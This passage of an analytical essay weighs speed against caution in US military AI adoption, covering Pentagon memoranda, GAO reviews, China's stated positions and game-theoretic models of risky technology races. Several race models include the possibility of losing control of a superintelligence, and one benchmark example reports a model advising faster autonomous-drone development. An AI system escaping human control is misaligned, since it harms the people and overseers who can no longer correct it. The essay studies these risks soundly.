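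Another argument for speed is that armed forces learn by using their systems. In the foreword to the Navy's strategy, Cao wrote that naval forces had defeated hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its proxies in 2026 while adapting unusually fast. If an enemy redesigns its drones every few weeks, a defence that has passed a year of tests may be ready only for last year's drones. Some faults also appear only in use, so a force that fields a system sooner should find them sooner, perhaps in an exercise or a small conflict instead of a major war. Hegseth accordingly asked for feedback from operators within days and for updates that outpace the enemy's.

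The deterrence argument for speed is that a rival is somewhat less likely to attack a military that has kept up in AI. A war between great powers could kill so many people that even a small reduction in its probability would outweigh many accidents. If such a war would kill 100,000 soldiers, lowering its yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points would save an average of 100 lives a year. The argument therefore does not require such a war to be likely.

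### The case for caution

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued for caution as a military supplier. US forces used Anthropic's models in operations against Iran, but NDTV reports that Amodei considers the technology too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and wants humans to make the final decision to use force. The administration shut Anthropic out of government systems after the company insisted on restrictions on such weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Amodei's position lost his company business, so it is hard to dismiss as salesmanship, although a supplier has an interest in avoiding blame if its product fails.

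Early fielding can make a military dependent on a system before anyone knows how well it works. GenAI.mil had 80,000 daily users when it launched in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026, according to The Decoder. People who rely on a tool get less practice working without it, and organisations retire the systems it replaces, as the Pentagon did when Maven replaced older data systems. If a serious fault then appears, a commander may knowingly keep using the faulty software because switching it off could leave the unit worse off than before it had the system.

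Trump's memorandum addresses part of this problem by calling for several suppliers, and for contracts or other measures that stop any company from disabling a system the forces depend on. But having a second supplier does little to help if staff officers have forgotten how to plan an operation without software.

Errors also spread further when many people use the same model, and an officer who checks an answer by asking the same model again may get the same mistake. If each of GenAI.mil's 1.5 million daily users asked one question and one answer in 100,000 was harmfully wrong (a hypothetical rate), there would be 15 harmful errors a day. Most would probably concern paperwork. If the Pentagon replaces its models every few months, staff will have to relearn where each new one goes wrong.

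Critics can also object that Hegseth's adoption measures do not show whether AI makes the forces more effective. A count of users shows only how many people opened a program. A Navy AI tool reportedly cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes, which is a large gain if the plans are as good as before, but the figure does not measure their quality. The Navy's main measure, "mean time to effect", is the time between capturing new data and acting on it, so a quick strike on the wrong building would score better than a slower strike on the right one.

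GAO's October 2026 review of ten Pentagon AI projects found that officials on six had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's 2021 tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ. The division that helps teach staff about the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The sample is small, though, and some projects were at an early stage. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

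### How each side answers the other

Advocates of speed can reply that corrections spread as widely as errors. One update can fix every copy of a model, while retraining a thousand analysts might take years. Hegseth also ordered modular designs so that the forces can replace a bad component without replacing the whole system. These are good answers if somebody notices the fault, which requires records of what each system recommended and what happened afterwards, and people with time to study them. The three officials' uncertainty about monitoring is therefore more worrying than it first appears. That uncertainty and the cuts to the test office weaken the argument that militaries learn by using AI, so advocates of speed have reasons to oppose both.

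The two sides are closer on measurement than their slogans suggest. Hegseth asked for measures of mission impact as well as use. Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, welcomed the Navy's strategy as "permission to sprint" but also wants every activity to connect to an outcome, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*. The Pentagon can count users within a day, but the effect on a mission may take months to establish or never become clear. Monthly reports will therefore tend to contain more data on use than on mission impact.

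Advocates of caution need a proposal that helps soldiers under drone attack, and longer testing is a poor one. They could accept early fielding of counter-drone systems, with limits on where a system operates, what it may shoot at and who must approve each shot. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum allows interim and conditional approvals of this kind. They could still demand longer tests for software that recommends which buildings to bomb, because a mistake there may kill dozens of people and take longer to discover. The memorandum already sets rules for one class of weapon, apparently without much trouble, which weakens any objection from Hegseth that sorting systems into classes would bring back the committees he wants to get rid of.

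Deterrence is harder to argue about because it depends on what a rival believes. A rival that has watched a system fail may not fear it, so a public accident could weaken deterrence more than a delay would have. But rivals do not usually see test reports, so large numbers of weapons of doubtful reliability may deter them about as well as reliable ones. This works only until a war begins, when the forces have to fight with those weapons.

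GAO questions whether the Pentagon has to choose between care and speed. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), subtitled "Requiring Mature Technologies Could Enable Shift to Rapid Delivery", found that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget. The V-22 and the F-35 fit GAO's view, since both were rushed and still slow. The view may fit software less well, because engineers can change code after delivery far more easily than a rotor.

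### China's stated approach

Trump's June memorandum says that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". It cites no evidence for this and does not name China, the rival American officials usually have in mind.

In a position paper on military AI submitted to a United Nations weapons conference in December 2021, the Chinese government urged states, and major powers in particular, to develop the technology prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. It also called for weapons to remain under human control and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

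Chinese leaders also want speed. A 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and in October 2022 Xi told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. China wrote the diplomatic paper for foreign governments, while Xi was speaking mainly to the party and the army, which probably explains much of the difference in tone. Neither the paper nor the speech contains Hegseth's claim that the risk of moving too slowly is greater than the risk of an imperfect system.

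Research suggests that Chinese officers and engineers share many of American testers' worries. In a 2024 study for CSET, Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI and found concerns about poor data, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust the systems. The Chinese army is still buying AI despite these concerns. Researchers at Georgetown University have analysed thousands of its procurement requests, which according to The Decoder show it testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, ship tracking, finding targets and spreading deepfakes.

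These journal articles and procurement requests show what their writers worry about and what the army wants to buy, but not how long China tests a system before fielding it. The Communist Party insists on absolute command of the armed forces, so it has its own reason to want weapons that commanders can control, but a weapon under their control can still endanger an airliner. China has no public equivalent of GAO's reports on American weapons testing. If American officials cut tests because they assume that China tests less, they are guessing, unless they have unreleased intelligence.

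### What evidence would justify Hegseth's ranking

To show that delay is the larger risk, Hegseth would need to estimate the harm from delay and from early fielding for the same system. For delay, he could compare the losses of units that have the system with those of similar units that do not. For early fielding, he would need the number of accidents, near misses and wrong recommendations for each version of the software, and how often people had used that version. Without usage figures, a dangerous system could look safer than a good one because fewer units had it.

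He would also need to show how much of the delay comes from testing. His counter-drone memorandum lists four causes of delay: authorisation to operate, permission to use radio frequencies, weapons safety reviews and legal reviews. Speeding up the paperwork for any of them might save months without removing any tests. But these permissions can matter for safety, since radar interference helped cause one of the Patriot shootdowns in 2003.

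The value of deterrence is much harder to estimate, because nobody can observe a war that did not happen. Good intelligence on rivals' progress would help a little. Trump has ordered the intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI and how other countries govern it, but his memorandum provides for sharing the findings with allies and partners, not with the public.

Neither Hegseth's January memorandum nor Trump's contains estimates of this kind. Hegseth required the AI office to send its monthly figures to the deputy secretary but did not order anyone to publish them. The figures officials have made public mostly concern users, hours saved and missiles stopped. Cao's figure of hundreds of intercepted drones and missiles shows that the Navy's defences can work, but not how much AI contributed. The public case for putting caution first is also incomplete, because GAO found weak oversight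 and worried staff but did not measure the resulting harm. Classified records may contain better evidence for either side.

Counter-drone systems would be a good place to start publicly collecting evidence on the effects of early fielding. A unit under attack may use one every day, it soon learns whether the drone got through, and a shot at a friendly aircraft is hard to hide. A few months of records, kept separately for each software version, could show whether early fielding had prevented more deaths than it caused. Similar records would be much less useful for judging software that recommends buildings to bomb, because investigators may need months to find out who was inside.

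## What models of risky technology races predict

Hegseth compared the risks of haste and delay for the United States, but a rival may respond to American haste by hurrying too. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have built models of such races. As in the models of interdependent security, one state's accident can harm another, but the race models add a prize for being first. Caution can therefore make a state lose the race, in addition to costing money.

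### One prize and one disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI, which works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

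If no team knows even its own capability, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. When *μ* = 1 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. With two teams, reducing enmity to 0.5 lowers the chance to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that information increases the danger. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and *μ* = 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, a 33 per cent risk if each knows its own, and about 42 per cent if each knows both teams'. Teams that learn they are close in capability cut back on safety to get ahead. But if enmity and *μ* are both 0.5, learning each other's capabilities lowers the risk from 78 to 67 per cent for teams that previously knew only their own.

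### Waiting or deploying

In Armstrong's model, teams choose once, and the team with the highest score always wins. In Stafford and colleagues' model, two states choose again in every period as they learn more about the technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and can see both its own level and its rival's. It can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version if it knows how to build one. After each period, it has some chance of moving up a level.

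A state at the top level can deploy the technology without risk. A state below the top level faces the highest risk of disaster when it deploys the most capable version it can build. A state at level 2 can deploy a level 1 version more safely than a state at level 1 can, because it understands that version better.

A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly. If it fails harmlessly, the race may continue. The winner receives 0 and the loser −*e*, where *e* is enmity, while a disaster gives both states −1. Enmity lies between 0 and 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster. Waiting gives a state time to reach a safe version, but its rival may win in the meantime.

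The draft's numerical examples may change, but a one-shot simplification with invented figures shows the main incentive. Suppose state B is behind and certain to lose if it does nothing. If it deploys, it has a probability *d* of causing a disaster and a probability *s* of failing harmlessly and then losing anyway. Otherwise it wins. Waiting gives B −*e*, and deploying gives it −*d* − *se*, so B deploys if

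*d* < (1 − *s*)*e*.

With *s* = 0.5, B accepts a disaster risk of up to 15 per cent at an enmity of 0.3, and up to 30 per cent at 0.6. At the 30 per cent limit, B has only a 20 per cent chance of winning. It accepts a larger risk of disaster, even though disaster is worse than defeat, because it expects to lose anyway.

### How a safer technology can raise the risk

Risk compensation follows from the same kind of choice. Suppose B can also deploy a weaker version, with a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a 75 per cent chance of failing harmlessly and a 20 per cent chance of winning. The powerful version still fails harmlessly half the time. At an enmity of 0.3, B prefers the powerful version if its disaster risk is below 12.5 per cent. At an enmity of 0.6, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. The table gives the total chance of disaster after B has chosen.

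| Disaster risk of the powerful version | Total risk at enmity 0.3 | Total risk at enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% (weaker version) | 5% (weaker version) |
| 18% | 5% (weaker version) | 18% (powerful version) |
| 12% | 12% (powerful version) | 12% (powerful version) |
| 3% | 3% (powerful version) | 3% (powerful version) |

If engineers reduce the powerful version's risk from 25 to 18 per cent, a bitterly hostile B switches to it, and the total risk more than triples. A further reduction to 12 per cent lowers the total risk, because B is already using that version. If B is less hostile, that same further reduction raises the total risk from 5 to 12 per cent, because only then does B switch from the weaker version. Only a very large improvement makes the total risk lower than it was at the start.

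In the full model, Stafford and colleagues similarly find that when rivals are not yet using the riskiest technologies, risk compensation can weaken or reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer. Switching to a riskier technology is rational for B because it raises B's chance of winning, but it makes state A, the leader, more likely both to suffer a disaster and to lose.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share results until they can make a powerful weapon much safer, or work on improving a weaker weapon that states might use instead. They do not conclude that safety research is harmful, and their warning applies to states that hold back because they fear an accident. If a state has not deployed a weapon because it cannot afford it, making the weapon safer is less likely to change its decision.

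Tests of military AI can also be wrong, and a misleading safety result can be worse than none. If B has an enmity of 0.6 and believes that engineers have reduced the risk from 25 to 15 per cent when it is still 25, B will switch and face the full 25 per cent risk.

### Why a rival that is behind can be more dangerous

According to Stafford and colleagues, a close race is the most dangerous kind if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, because the laggard then does not use a risky technology until it catches up. But if hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it uses the technology while it is still behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

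In the one-shot example, suppose B's only available version has a 10 per cent disaster risk. At an enmity of 0.3, B's limit is 15 per cent, so it deploys. More knowledge might let B field an equally capable version with a 1 per cent risk, which would make it a stronger but safer competitor for A. At an enmity of 0.1, B's limit is only 5 per cent, so it does not deploy while it is behind. Catching up could then lead B to deploy the safer version, creating a 1 per cent risk where there had been none.

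The laggard's technology also needs a reasonable chance of working. If B's version failed harmlessly 90 per cent of the time, B's limit at an enmity of 0.6 would drop from 30 to 6 per cent. A state far enough behind may therefore give up, and become dangerous only once it starts to catch up.

The leader, A, may hurry too. If its rival, B, is likely to cause a disaster that would also harm A, A has a reason to end the race before B can win it. Stafford and colleagues compare the safest outcomes the two states could reach without an agreement, so real rivals that expect the worst of each other may end up less safe than the model suggests.

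A small lead over a bitter rival could be more dangerous than no lead, and a very large lead could be safer than either. Stafford and colleagues caution against trying to manage the gap between rivals for its own sake, because reducing their enmity may work better. The leader could also share technology in return for the laggard's restraint, but according to *The IAEA Solution*, when the prize is large, this works only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow.

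A laggard might also attack the leader, a possibility the model leaves out. *The Manhattan Trap* cites a war game about a race to build transformative AI in which states that had fallen behind regularly went to war. Players' choices under the game's rules don't show how often governments would do the same, but they suggest that a frustrated laggard could do something more dangerous than deploy an untested system.

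### What rivals know about each other

In Stafford's model, states can see each other's progress, but real military programmes are often secret. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares races in which states know neither side's capability, only their own, or both. It keeps Armstrong's trade-off between safety and performance but adds luck, so the better performer does not always win.

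In some models of technology races, "decisiveness" is the degree to which a lead in performance ensures victory. In a race with a decisiveness of 1, a state that gives up 10 percentage points of safety against an equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 52.5 per cent. With a decisiveness of 50, the same sacrifice raises it to more than 99 per cent. States therefore tend to sacrifice more safety in more decisive races.

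Learning a rival's capability can lower the risk if the states are far apart in capability, because neither gains much by cutting safety. If they are close, both may cut it sharply. In the paper's main example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous when it is higher. At a decisiveness of about 6, giving up 10 percentage points of safety raises a state's chance of beating an equally capable rival to about 65 per cent.

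Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States might not have raced if the Soviets had actually been ahead and proved it.

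The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 gave better information but had a similar effect. It showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit less than four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s without setting off a race with its rivals.

These cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for its predictions about safety because they mainly show how quickly states built things, not which tests the states skipped. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose the cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how often information has the opposite effect.

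If state A published the performance of its air defences, the information might discourage rival state B if B were far behind, or alarm B if it were close. To predict B's reaction, A would need to know how capable B was, which B has reasons to hide. The model also treats capability as a single number, whereas a state could publish how it tests a system without revealing the system's range or accuracy.

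### Prisoner's dilemmas and trust dilemmas

A rival's promise not to race is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, like the one over costly safety, because each state would race even if it believed the promise. In a trust dilemma, a state prefers to hold back unless its rival races.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Its example gives A these payoffs, and B's are symmetrical:

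| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **A races** | 2 | 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by also holding back and only 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Changing the 2 to 12 would make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

With the payoffs in the table, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is above about 11 per cent. If holding back alone gave A −20 instead of 0, that threshold would rise to about 72 per cent. Both states would still be better off cooperating, but a little doubt about each other could now prevent it.

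*The Manhattan Trap* bases its payoffs on racing advocates' assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival that thought it was losing might attack the project before it was finished. Even a successful project could give a few people enough power to overthrow their own democracy. These dangers, and the possible loss of control over the superintelligence, make winning the race much less attractive.

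The paper also explains why a state might race despite the risks. Suppose the United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one and that this will lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the United States considers those outcomes equally bad, it will build the system. An agreement could change this decision only by lowering the 20 per cent risk, so the United States would need a way to check that China was complying.

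Treating conquest and extinction as equally bad is doubtful. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) does the same in its own race model, but says that states would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. According to the paper, accounting for this preference could make racing more tempting in some cases, because losing would be less bad. In the American example, however, accounting for it could make holding back more attractive, since part of the 20 per cent is the risk of Chinese dominance.

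*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls the AI arms race a prisoner's dilemma. It assumes that states value relative capability more than absolute safety, and that they see defeat as an immediate danger but misaligned AI as a future one. Under these assumptions, a state that pauses while its rival races loses security, so each state cuts its alignment work to the minimum. This paper and *The Manhattan Trap* disagree mainly about what states fear most, a question game theory cannot settle.

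*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows how the same race can be either kind of dilemma. In its model, two states can each race towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause to make it safe. In a simplified version with invented chances of winning, each state has a 50 per cent chance if both make the same choice, and a state that races alone has a 70 per cent chance. A safe win is worth 1 to a state, a safe loss 0, and a catastrophe −*C* to both.

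- If *C* is below about 0.9, the states face a prisoner's dilemma.
- If *C* is between about 0.9 and 2.8, they face a trust dilemma.
- If *C* is above about 2.8, each pauses whatever the other does.

In the full model, one state can also have a lead. The leader may then pause while the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". This resembles the case of the frustrated laggard in Stafford's model, but here the leader's caution gives the laggard its opportunity.

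Roussel and colleagues argue that growing public and expert concern about AI makes a joint pause more likely, because governments act on the harm they perceive. A government may perceive that harm differently from the public, however. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. That is a reason to check the paper's assumptions, but not evidence that its mathematics is wrong.

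### Recent models and experiments

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, a state may rationally race despite a risk of extinction because it expects certain ruin if it comes second. The paper calls these conditions the "suicide region". The region disappears if the winner shares enough of the prize that coming second is no longer ruinous. A military advantage would be difficult to share this way because the winner could use it to break its promise to share.

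Other recent models concern companies. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop a technology while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the technology gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms may race even if safety research advances almost as fast as they can develop the technology. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which firms can race forever if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to agree on a slower pace.

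These results partly support *The Manhattan Trap*, since a sufficiently dangerous race can give selfish rivals a reason to slow down. A moderate danger, however, may not frighten them enough to do so. According to UChicago Harris, a University of Chicago working paper finds that limiting the number of AI firms and supporting those that remain can improve safety, because they then have the resources for both safety and capability. No authority could limit the number of rival states this way.

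Researchers have also given such choices to AI models. In one scenario from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, the defence minister of a mid-sized state must decide whether to limit autonomous strike drones or speed up their development. In the published example, Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up development and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the drones. One example cannot show how either model usually behaves, and it is weak evidence of how a real minister would choose. But if ministers consult such models, the advice they get could depend on which company's model they buy.

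### How well the assumptions fit military AI

Many of these models assume a prize large enough to settle the rivalry, but most military AI offers much less. *The Manhattan Trap* itself argues that if improvements came gradually, rivals could keep up with projects of their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly argue that a state is unlikely to cut many corners on the next generation of fighter jets or tanks, even against a bitter rival, because losing that race would leave it only slightly worse off.

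State A's air defences are more like a new tank than like superintelligence. If they reach the border two years after B's, A is at a disadvantage only for those two years. With enmity as low as 0.02, the acceptable disaster risk in the one-shot example would fall to 1 per cent. This suggests that races to build ordinary military AI should be less reckless than the models of superintelligence predict.

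However, ordinary accidents are also much less harmful than the models' disasters. Armstrong and Stafford both assume that losing is no worse than the disaster. That is reasonable for a nuclear war, but a government might think falling behind in air defence is worse than a small chance of shooting down an airliner. If it considered defeat twice as bad as the accident, *e* would be 2, and a laggard with a 50 per cent chance of harmless failure would gamble no matter how high the accident risk was.

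The results of the simplified version of Roussel's model depend heavily on the 15 per cent risk. If racing carried a 1 per cent risk instead and improved the chance of winning by as much as before, the harm from a catastrophe would have to be about 28 times the value of winning before a state would pause alongside a rival it trusted. An accident with one air-defence battery might not be that harmful, but the state might not gain much from the battery either. The ratio of harm to gain could differ greatly between a border battery and a nuclear warning system, for example, so neither kind of dilemma describes military AI as a whole.

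The models also tend to assume that the disaster harms both sides equally. India's missile landed in Pakistan and harmed India much less than it would have if it had hit an Indian town. If an accident harms the laggard only half as much as the one-shot example assumes, the risk the laggard will accept at an enmity of 0.3 doubles to 30 per cent. Accidents that mostly harm other countries therefore give a state less reason for caution than these models suggest.

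In Armstrong's model and the basic version of Emery-Xu's, only the winner can cause a disaster, but armies that come second still field their systems. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let both sides contribute to the risk, states invest less in safety, because each gives up speed for a benefit that also depends on what the other does. Safety can fall by half when both states contribute equally to the risk, enmity is at its maximum and neither knows its capability.

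Finally, the models treat each state as one decision-maker weighing victory against disaster. The V-22's managers cut tests to meet a funding deadline, and better relations with a rival state might not have changed that deadline. A contractor may want the next order, and an officer may want to avoid blame for a delay. People with such motives can start a race to the bottom on safety without a foreign rival, or keep one going after the rival has dropped out. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, for the claim that the Manhattan Project continued to take unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany, its original rival, would lose the war. The continuing war with Japan may explain some of this.

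## Whether rivalry makes military AI less safe in practice

The race models assume that states hurry because of one another. Whether armed forces actually do this is an empirical question. The phrase "arms race" tends to confuse that question, because an arms race as scholars define it can happen with or without proper testing.

### Spending and the arms-race test

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre compared military AI with the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race. Under that definition, two or more rivals of roughly comparable strength raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, in response to each other rather than for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and arms-race growth at more than 10 per cent, sometimes as much as 25. Scharre thought US spending on military AI was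 far too low for an arms race. Bloomberg Government had found about 5 billion dollars of AI research and development in the US defence budget for 2020, roughly 0.7 per cent of the total.

He still held this view in October 2025, when he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI took up about 1 per cent of the budget. He said that when defence leaders called AI their top priority, their actual top priority was the F-35. But his figure covers one country's spending in one year, while Wallace's test concerns growth in at least two countries. AI spending could double every year and still be a small share of the budget for some time.

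American spending plans have since grown sharply. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) sets out a total increase of about 42 per cent, with 53.6 billion dollars for "drone dominance" and 20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. MeriTalk reported a request of 58.5 billion dollars for AI and joint command and control, including 46 billion for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal". *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) describes plans for secure data centres and AI supercomputers under the same initiative.

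The 58.5 billion is about 4 per cent of the request, nearly six times the share in 2020, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the older one covered only research and development, while the newer one includes command networks and money for several years. Spread evenly over five years, the arsenal's 46 billion would be about 0.6 per cent of the requested budget each year.

Congress may not provide all of this money. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists 350 billion of the 1,450 billion dollars requested as mandatory spending, which the administration hoped to get through reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget bills. Lackey (2026) noted in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that leading Republican appropriators had cast doubt on that plan by July. Without the 350 billion, the budget would grow by about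 8 per cent before inflation, which is below Wallace's threshold.

The reasons for the increase are mixed too. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cites China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also munitions shortages that American operations in 2026 had exposed. The department promoted its request partly as a source of hundreds of thousands of jobs, a kind of domestic motive that Wallace excluded.

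China's official defence budget rose by 7.2 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, before adjusting for inflation. Outside estimates of its total spending are higher, and the government publishes no figure for military AI. In 2021, CSET estimated that the Chinese army spent low billions of dollars a year on AI, but that estimate is too old to compare with the American request. So Scharre's claim still holds on the public figures, but less securely than in 2021. The United States would easily pass the growth test if Congress funded the whole request, and nobody outside China can say how fast Chinese spending on military AI is growing.

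How the two states spend their AI budgets matters more for safety than the total they spend. A state could double its AI budget and use the increase to build test ranges, or spend the same amount as before and cut its tests to finish sooner.

### A race to field and a race in combat speed

A race to field air defences starts when state A believes state B's will be ready first. State A cuts its tests to keep up. State B's intelligence officers see new batteries arriving at the border but not the tests A skipped, so they conclude that A's engineers are ahead, and B cuts its own tests. State A sees B hurrying and takes this as proof of its original belief, even if that belief was false.

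How much rivalry shortens testing depends on how suspicious the two states are and how strongly they react. Suppose, with invented figures, that each would test for 12 months without a rival, but cuts half a month for every month under 12 that it expects the other to take. If they believed each other's schedules, neither would cut anything. But suppose each suspects the other will finish three months sooner than it appears. A expects B to finish in 9 months and cuts its own tests to 10.5. B then expects A to finish in 7.5 months and cuts its tests to 9.75. The cuts continue until both test for 9 months. If each cut three-quarters of a month instead of half, the same suspicion would reduce testing to 3 months.

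Scharre's interview with Rodriguez contains a reason for A to react less. Scharre estimated that the US military was five to ten years behind the leading AI companies in adopting the technology, so a lead of six to 12 months over Chinese companies made no difference to it. He thinks the two countries are competing to find good uses for AI that both will have. If so, six more months of testing would put A at very little disadvantage. Hegseth's 30-day target for new models may shorten the wait for software, but officers could still need years to learn what it is good for.

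A race in combat speed can push rivals to let deployed weapons act with less human approval. Suppose A's crews take ten seconds to approve a shot, and A's officers believe that B's drones attack without waiting for approval. A lets its software fire unless somebody objects. B's drones then face faster fire, so B's commanders remove whatever approvals they had kept. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if a rival's machines made faster decisions, even bad ones. Some Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions.

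So far this has happened only in narrow areas, such as missile defense, where warships have had automatic modes since at least the 1980s. Scharre expects the larger change to take decades.

Better testing slows the race to field systems first, but it can intensify the race to make them act faster in combat, because commanders may be more willing to remove the human check from a system that has done well in trials. The race for faster combat also makes hurried fielding more dangerous, because it removes the person who might have caught a fault the testers missed.

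Both loops depend on beliefs that are hard to correct. An officer can count a rival's tanks, but can't tell from a photograph how good a drone's software is or whether a person approves its attacks. Fear of a rival's unseen weapons programme has helped spread weapons before. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* gives the example of Germany, whose interest in chemical weapons in the First World War came partly from fear of French work on poison gas. Gas increased the suffering on both sides without giving either a significant advantage.

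### Whether rivals are less careful

The US National Security Commission on AI wrote in 2021 that Russia and China would probably field AI systems after "less rigorous" testing than comparable American ones, and that their systems might be unsafe. Scharre, who quotes this judgment, writes that it is "undoubtedly true" that the two countries care less than the United States about ethics, safety or international law.

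There is at least some military evidence for Russia. Scharre notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had a much higher accident rate than American ones. But he also describes the US submarine force as an exception within the American military, and credits its extremely low accident rate to strict procedures such as the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, so the gap between the two countries may be smaller in other forces. The Navy created SUBSAFE in 1963, only after the submarine *Thresher* had sunk with 129 people aboard, but kept it for the rest of the Cold War despite the rivalry with the Soviet Union.

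China fits the commission's view less easily. Jeffrey Ding told Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, that China has achieved a "remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power and often leads the world on their safety measures. He said the US Federal Aviation Administration held up China as a model when it was helping India improve its air safety. He found China's record puzzling because people usually credit safety to a free press and democratic institutions, which make it harder to hide violations.

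One obstacle in Chinese aviation was that people feared punishment for reporting mistakes. American regulators had dealt with this fear by protecting people who reported them. According to Ding's early interviews, China instead increased the punishment for staying silent and ended up with similarly rigorous reporting.

An army could copy that rule, since it can punish failure to report more easily than an airline can. But the rule works best where inspectors can check the reports, and a damaged aircraft is easier to check than a bad recommendation from targeting software. Scharre's interview with Rodriguez gives a Soviet example of unreliable reporting. In the 1980s the KGB fed possible signs of an American surprise attack into a computer system called VRYAN. KGB agents had incentives to produce reports, and the data they sent in was bogus.

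Ding also credits international industry associations, in which companies share accident data privately and press the weakest members to improve. One airline's crash hurts the reputation of all the others, so airlines have a reason to help each other improve. Nuclear operators formed such an association after Chernobyl. Rival armies have nothing similar, because they don't share a reputation and each may welcome failures in the other's systems, such as air defences that don't work in snow.

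The civilian record therefore shows that China can run dangerous technology safely under an authoritarian government, but not that its army does so. It counts against any argument that China's political system must make its weapons unsafe. It is much weaker evidence of how thoroughly a Chinese drone unit tests its software, just as an American airline's safety record would be poor evidence about the Patriot missile system.

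Even if the commission was right, its judgment is a weak reason to hurry. If B's air defences are poorly tested and often fail, they are less of a threat to A in a war than their numbers suggest, but they also put A's airliners at greater risk in peacetime. The commission wanted the United States to improve its own testing and warn others that unsafe systems could cause inadvertent escalation, and it did not recommend matching rivals' standards.

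### Horowitz's case that militaries will hold back

Horowitz doubts that competition will push armed forces into trusting bad AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he writes that many predictions of danger assume states will act against their own interests. Militaries want weapons that work, and they like to keep full control of them, especially those that can cause mass destruction. Leaders want to decide for themselves whether a conflict escalates, so they have a reason not to leave that decision to a machine. Horowitz writes that fear that AI is hard to validate is already a key obstacle to its adoption in the US military.

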